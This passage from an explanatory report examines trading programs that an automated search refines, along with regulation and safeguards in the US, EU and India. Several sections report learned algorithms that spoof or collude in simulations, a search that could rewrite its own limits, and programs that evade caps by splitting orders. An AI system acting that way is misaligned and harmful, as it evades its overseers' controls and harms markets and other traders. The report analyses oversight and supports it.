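Surveys cover many more firms than the contests, but they measure different things. In *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reported that firms trading with their own money used machine learning in an estimated 80–100% of their trading algorithms. A program counts as using machine learning if software fitted its price forecast to data, even if a person then tested the program and approved every update, so the estimate doesn't show that most trading software writes itself.

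The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, asked about autonomy more directly in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that responded, 75% were using AI. Some automated decision-making took place in 55% of the reported uses, but only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. These figures cover everything from fraud detection to customer service, so the share for trading could be quite different. Autonomy is also separate from refinement, since a fully autonomous program may never change, and a program that a search rewrites every night may still need a person's approval for each trade. A survey of unreviewed refinement would need questions about how often software changes a live program and who checks the new version.

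Firms may also exaggerate their use of AI. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of AI adoption with "a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it.

### Private investors and a fund with one employee

Ordinary investors can now automate their trading, which once took a company with thousands of computers. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who "vibe-code" trading algorithms by telling a language model what they want and letting it write the code, and others who hand their share portfolios to AI agents. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) also reports that agents are managing real money. Brokers such as Robinhood have made this easier, and Wang cites a system in which users have funded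 thousands of agents.

Vibe-coding comes closer to automated refinement than handing an account to an agent that only picks shares, which does not count as refinement. *More of the Disease, Faster* (Longmore, 2026) describes a "vibe quant" movement whose members have a language model read the research, turn it into strategies, backtest them and trade them live while a person supervises. Longmore expects this to cost people a lot of money.

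A supervisor who cannot read code can only check the program's backtest. This check adds almost nothing, because the search already chose the program for its backtest. Approved search with such a supervisor is therefore very close to automatic deployment in practice.

A private investor can still help by setting rules. When Wang told one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to keep 30% of the account in cash in uncertain or falling markets, it held much less in shares in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points, and its worst drawdown fell by 9.4 points. Wang concludes that agents are better at carrying out their owner's rules than at finding profitable ideas. An investor who also asks an agent to find the strategy is relying on its weaker ability.

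Bracket22 is a more professional version of the same arrangement. Its founder, Brian Kelly, closed a cryptocurrency hedge fund in early 2025 and now trades only his own money, with AI agents instead of staff. According to Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, an agent called Desmond can test strategies all weekend. Another looks for weaknesses in the reasoning, and a third collects the results for Kelly, who makes the final decision. Bracket22 is therefore an example of approved search, if Desmond builds on its earlier results rather than just testing a fixed list.

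Kelly is an experienced trader with his own money at stake, so his approval probably means more than a beginner's, but he sees only the strategies that survive the weekend. He hasn't said how many Desmond tests. At the pace of the *MadEvolve* search, a 60-hour weekend would produce about 4,000 versions, enough for one to have an impressive backtest by luck. The agent that criticises the strategies might notice this, but Wallstreetcn points out that agents built on similar models and data can share a blind spot. The reviewing agent in AQuA had that problem when it approved the leaking volume ratio.

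Kelly says the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, compared with about $5 million to run the old fund, and that he is at least ten times as productive. The savings are believable, but they don't show that the strategies work, and he hasn't disclosed any returns or drawdowns.

### What professional traders say

At large firms, people still approve the trades. ThinkAdvisor reports that banks and hedge funds use language models for research, memos and fraud detection, but "human in the loop" is still the motto when real money is at stake. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said in November 2026 that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an obvious interest in believing this.

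Some of their managers are less sure. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, one executive wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Two people would then supervise eight agents, and they probably couldn't review every trade, let alone every change to a program. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) reports a more modest proposal, in which agents help human managers by analysing investments and risks.

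The most useful professional testimony on live trading of AI-assisted strategies comes from Chris Taylor, a partner at a London trading firm. In Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds*, Taylor said that AI tools produce new signals that "massively boost" a strategy in backtests but add far less in live trading. Taylor said this happens even when researchers correct for the number of ideas tried, prevent look-ahead leakage and keep testing on later data. This agrees with the theory and with most of the backtest experiments, and Taylor has seen it happen with real money. But Taylor gave no figures, and established firms benefit from the belief that newcomers with AI tools can't compete.

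Taylor's experience also suggests why firms keep a person in the process. If most AI-made improvements perform worse than expected in live trading, a firm that deployed them automatically would repeatedly lose money on them.

### Missing failures and hidden successes

Published results probably make AI funds look better than they are. Fortune (2021) cites a study by the research firm Cerulli in which AI-driven hedge funds returned 34% over three years, compared with 12% for hedge funds overall. Hedge funds usually choose whether to report their results to databases, and weak funds often stop reporting or close. Suppose many funds have no skill, and their annual results vary around zero with a standard deviation of 8%. If only the better half report, their average gain is about 6.4%. Good databases try to keep the records of closed funds, but they can't include funds that never reported.

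Small funds can also attract more attention than their results deserve. Anthony Ledford, chief scientist at the hedge fund Man AHL, told Gulf News that many AI funds "don't come back with much at all" when you ask how many hundreds of millions of dollars they trade.

Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the results of public trading bots are so far indistinguishable from random. Izydorczyk expects anyone who finds a method that works to keep it secret, since a strategy earns less once others copy it. A large trading firm could therefore be profiting from automated refinement today without any public sign of it. The argument is plausible, but it isn't evidence that such a firm exists.

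The same secrecy makes it hard to tell how far automation has gone. Sentient is the only fund discussed here whose own description suggests that a search created programs and put them into live trading without anyone approving each one. Among these funds and contests, there is no documented case of a search that rewrote its own instructions or scoring rule while its programs traded real money. A firm that had built such a search would have little reason to announce it.

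## Limits, human approval and the law

Sentient's two supervisors could press their red button without understanding any of the genes in its programs. Several other safeguards work even if nobody has read the code, because they act on a program's orders and holdings, regardless of how the program arrived at them.

### Safeguards outside the program

*Pre-trade limits* are checks that software makes before an order reaches the exchange. A cap on order size blocks an order for 100,000 shares from a program that should be buying 1,000. A price band blocks orders too far from the market price, and a message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send. Owners can add a position cap, which limits the total holding, and a loss cap, which stops trading once the account has lost a set amount.

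A *kill switch* cancels all the orders a program has waiting in the market but does not sell its holdings. Selling everything at once could do more damage, since a large, hasty sale may have started the flash crash.

Exchanges have their own safeguard, the *trading halt*. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and they pause a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. A halt gives buyers time to return, but it doesn't protect the owner of a faulty program, who can't sell until trading resumes. Many cryptocurrency markets have no halts.

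*Staged release* means giving a new program little money at first and more if it performs well. This suits programs that seldom change. If every version has to trade with $50,000 for 20 days before it gets more, a program that changes nightly never leaves the first stage. Its owner must either update it less often or let new versions trade with the larger amount that an older version qualified for.

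These limits are of little use if the search can edit them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, advises firms in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) to write hard limits into the trading algorithm itself where possible. That is sensible when people maintain the code, but an automated search could rewrite the limits along with the rest of the algorithm, so they should be in separate software that the search can't access.

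### A program that doubles its bets

Suppose an owner has a $2 million account and a program that holds $50,000 of one company's stock. Every night a search revises the program. If the new version earns more than the old one in the backtest, it goes live and holds twice as much of the stock. Separate software limits each order to $100,000, the whole position to $1 million, losses to $50,000 a day, and order prices to within 5% of the market price.

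After four successful revisions, the program holds $800,000. The fifth version would hold $1.6 million, but the position cap limits it to $1 million. Without that cap, ten successful revisions would take the position to $51.2 million if a lender were willing to fund it.

The other limits don't stop the growth. The program can go from $800,000 to $1.6 million and stay under the order cap by buying in eight pieces of $100,000, which is why ESMA expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits an order. The price band has no effect on a program that buys at ordinary prices. The loss cap works only after a loss, and if the share falls 5% in a day, the $800,000 position loses $40,000, which is within the cap. If bad news arrives overnight and the share opens 20% lower, even the capped position loses $200,000 before any software can react.

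The position cap must also cover the whole account. If the owner gave each night's version its own $1 million allowance and kept the shares that earlier versions had bought, the account could hold $5 million in shares after five versions.

Some harmful programs would comply with all four limits. A program that loses $2,000 a day stays under the daily cap but loses $500,000 in a 250-day year. A cap on total drawdown would eventually stop it, but would not stop a program that places $90,000 of sell orders to make the price dip, buys $20,000 of shares slightly cheaper and then cancels the sell orders. Each of those orders is small and the account makes money. A message limit would stop the program only if it did this very often.

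Limits on individual accounts also don't prevent crowding. A hundred owners could each hold $1 million of the same shares, all within their caps, and then sell $100 million at once. Trading programs that had learned to collude would be even further below their limits, because the algorithms in the collusion experiments made more money by trading less.

### United States: limits at the broker

American securities law makes brokers responsible for the main limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that pass this access on to customers. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), requires controls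 that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it appears to be a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so a customer's automated search for better programs can't alter them.

The rule applies the same way to a program that changes nightly as to one that never changes. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether tonight's version is a new algorithm, or to approve it. But it lets the broker choose the thresholds, and a threshold that protects the broker may be far too high to protect the customer. If the broker's limit were $10 million, the doubling program would reach $6.4 million before its eighth revision hit the limit.

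The American rules also involve people in other ways. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes regular tests of the controls, an annual certification by the broker's chief executive and reviews after trading for signs of manipulation. It also cites a requirement that people at member firms register if they are involved in designing, developing or significantly modifying trading algorithms. The natural reading is that whoever is responsible for an automated search must register and take the exam, but one registered person could then be responsible for 250 versions a year without having read any of them.

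Rule 15c3-5 covers securities. The CFTC regulates futures, and so far it has raised questions about autonomous agents without settling them. At a forum on 28 October 2026, its chair, Michael Selig, said that the current framework assumes regulators can identify each participant and what it does, as EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports. Selig asked who would be responsible for an agent's actions and whether its developer should register, and warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* adds that he asked the industry for suggestions. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software with their clients. The proposal didn't address how trading programs change, and withdrawing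 it didn't affect the existing broker controls.

### European Union: a person for each substantial update

EU law makes automatic deployment much harder. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), before an investment firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm that executes orders, it must test the algorithm away from the live market and get authorisation from a person designated by senior management. The firm must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, its positions and the number of markets it trades in.

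Once the algorithm is trading, the firm needs pre-trade limits like those in the example and a kill switch that cancels unexecuted orders. It must know which algorithm sent each order, so a program that changes nightly should attach a version number to every order. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Alerts alone would be too slow for an accident like Knight Capital's, in which the program added about $12.5 million of unwanted positions every five seconds. The regulation therefore also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on.

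A nightly version needs authorisation if it is a substantial update, a term the regulation doesn't define. ESMA's briefing defines the term to include any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance with the rules, such as changing how the algorithm sets quantities or retraining a machine-learning component. The doubling program changes its quantities every time, so each successful version would need a person's authorisation.

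Smaller steps are harder to judge. A program that raised its position by 2% a night would never make a change that looked important, but after 250 nights its position would be 141 times as large. ESMA warns about this kind of drift and expects firms to manage it. One simple way to do this is to compare each version with the last one that a person fully reviewed, instead of with the previous day's.

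ESMA's inclusion of retraining makes it hard for a firm to argue that it authorised the search as a whole and that the nightly versions are just its normal output, particularly when the search rewrites code. However, the briefing isn't binding, and it only describes it as good practice to "consider retesting" after such changes. The regulation's record-keeping rule is a bigger problem for the firm, which must be able to show who made and who approved every material change. It could perhaps name the employee who runs the search as the maker, but it couldn't truthfully name an approver if nobody reviewed the change.

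An EU investment firm that automatically deployed substantial updates would therefore probably be breaking the law. The firm may search for updates automatically if a person approves them before they are deployed, and one approval a night could be enough if the review behind it is proportionate to the change. The law doesn't require a person to approve each trade. ESMA accepts that AI-generated signals often lead to orders "with no human intervention" and asks firms to allow for this when they set their limits.

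ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm would struggle to meet that standard with some of the evolved currency rules that Neely and colleagues could not simplify. The EU's AI Act adds little here, because it does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

Britain kept the 2017 regulation in its own law when it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it planned no extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing rules, which already include the authorisation requirement.

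### India: registering each algorithm

India's rules for ordinary investors go furthest in treating a changed program as a new one. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (SEBI, 2025), a circular from the country's securities regulator, requires brokers to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer and approval for any modification. Every order carries an identifier, and the exchange can use a kill switch on a single algorithm. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, after SEBI (2025) postponed them because many brokers were not ready.

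SEBI sets extra conditions for programs whose logic users can't see or replicate, which it classes as *black boxes*. The provider of such a program must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider must register the program as a new algorithm and write a new report.

A black box that changes nightly can hardly meet these conditions. According to the broker Angel One, registration takes ten working days, or seven for algorithms that disclose their logic and only execute orders. The search would produce ten more versions while the exchange was approving the first. A provider could instead update about once a fortnight, which would also leave time for a real review. However, the process doesn't guarantee that the exchange would notice an overfitted strategy or a subtle leak.

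The rules are much lighter for people who write their own programs. Tiwari (2025) reports in *NSE issues compliance standards to regulate algo trading from August* that they need to register an algorithm only if it sends more than ten orders a second. Orders from slower programs carry a generic identifier, according to Kotak Neo's *NSE’s New Retail Algo Trading Rules*. An investor could therefore let a language model rewrite a slow program every night without asking the exchange. The broker must still monitor the orders, but the identifier wouldn't show which version of the program had sent them.

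The threshold of ten orders a second is generous, allowing 225,000 orders over India's trading day of six and a quarter hours. It catches programs that could flood an exchange with messages, but manipulation doesn't always need that many. Another restriction applies at any speed. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), states that algorithms may not place market orders, which accept whatever price is available.

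SEBI may soon ask for more human involvement. In November 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, announced forthcoming AI guidelines that would keep people in charge of critical decisions, according to IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). Firms could continue automatic deployment only if replacing a trading program didn't count as a critical decision. The Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives mentioned at the start instead put overall accountability first.

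### When nobody meant to manipulate

A search that scores versions partly on live profits could produce one that places and cancels misleading orders, as Byrd's learning algorithm did in simulation. If the owner asked only for profit, whether anyone has broken the law depends heavily on the country.

American law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, and other manipulation charges usually require intent or recklessness. Courts can find intent in the instructions that a person gave a programmer. In 2015, in the first American criminal trial for spoofing, the programmer who built Michael Coscia's software testified about what Coscia had asked it to do. If an automated search had produced the strategy, no programmer could testify about such instructions. Prosecutors would probably have to show what the owner knew. That would be hard when the program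 had only just learned to spoof, but much easier if staff had seen an alert about the orders and kept the program running for days.

In the EU, a regulator can often act against market manipulation without proving intent, though criminal charges generally require it. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader can show that they had a legitimate reason and followed accepted market practice.

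Both systems can also punish a firm for poor supervision alone. Knight Capital paid a penalty for its weak controls, although nobody suggested that it had meant to disrupt the market. The EU regulation requires investment firms to run automated surveillance for manipulation, so a firm without it is in breach even if its programs never manipulate the market.

That surveillance can be too slow when programs change nightly. The regulation allows alerts to arrive at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if people do part of the work. By then the search may have replaced the suspicious version, possibly with one built from the same code. The profit from the suspicious trades has also already raised the old version's score. The firm would have to keep every version, trace the behaviour through the old version's descendants and remove it from all of them. Waiting for the surveillance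 results before each update would be simpler, and would delay the update by a day.

Learned collusion is harder to address by law. American and European competition law mainly covers agreements or contact between firms, and the algorithms that Dou and colleagues studied colluded without either. An investigator might find a pattern of punishment in trading records, but would still have to explain which law it broke.

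### Should a person approve every version?

People can't review every program that a search generates. At half an hour each, the 990 versions from a single *MadEvolve* search would take one reviewer more than twelve working weeks. But the owner of a program refined nightly deploys only one version a day, so reviewing each deployed version would take about 125 hours a year, which is manageable for a trading firm. The objection that review takes too much time is much stronger for live rewriting, in which the program might change every few minutes.

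The benefit of the half-hour is less certain. A person found AQuA's leaking volume ratio after an automated reviewer had approved it, which is good evidence that people can catch faults that software misses. But that person was already investigating a suspicious result. Somebody who has approved 200 harmless changes in a row will probably read the next one less carefully. Knight's staff overlooked a series of warning emails.

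Even a fairly good reviewer misses some harmful versions. If a search produces five of them a year and the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets through. Two Sigma's case suggests that a reviewer who reads only the code can also miss harmful changes to settings stored elsewhere.

These weaknesses are an argument for relying on external limits. A position cap works in a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on anyone staying alert or understanding the program. It also protects against mistakes by human programmers, which caused the best-documented accidents. If the worst possible loss is small and the owner can afford it, a reviewer may do more good by testing the limits and the kill switch than by reading every version.

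This argument is convincing for the owner's losses, as long as the owner allows for overnight price jumps. It is much weaker for harm to other people, because the misleading orders in the earlier example complied with every cap. Surveillance may catch such orders, but only after other traders have lost money. Limits also don't show whether a program is sound or its backtest was inflated by leaked data, so an owner who relies on them alone will discover each bad version only by losing money on it.

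Reviewing certain kinds of change would be a better use of a person's time than reviewing every version. Manipulation is most likely to appear in the part of a program that places and cancels orders. A person could review that part once and lock it, leaving the search to improve the forecasts using approved operations, as AQuA does. Any later change to the locked part would need approval. This would restrict the kind of change that produced the largest simulated profit in the Bitcoin experiment. The position cap would still be needed, because a new forecaster can cause much larger drawdowns even when the trading rules stay the same, as it did in that experiment.

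A large firm can divide this work among traders, risk managers and compliance staff. A private investor whose program rewrites itself overnight has no such staff and may not be able to read the code. The broker's limits are likely to be the only ones someone else maintains, and the broker may have chosen them mainly to protect itself.
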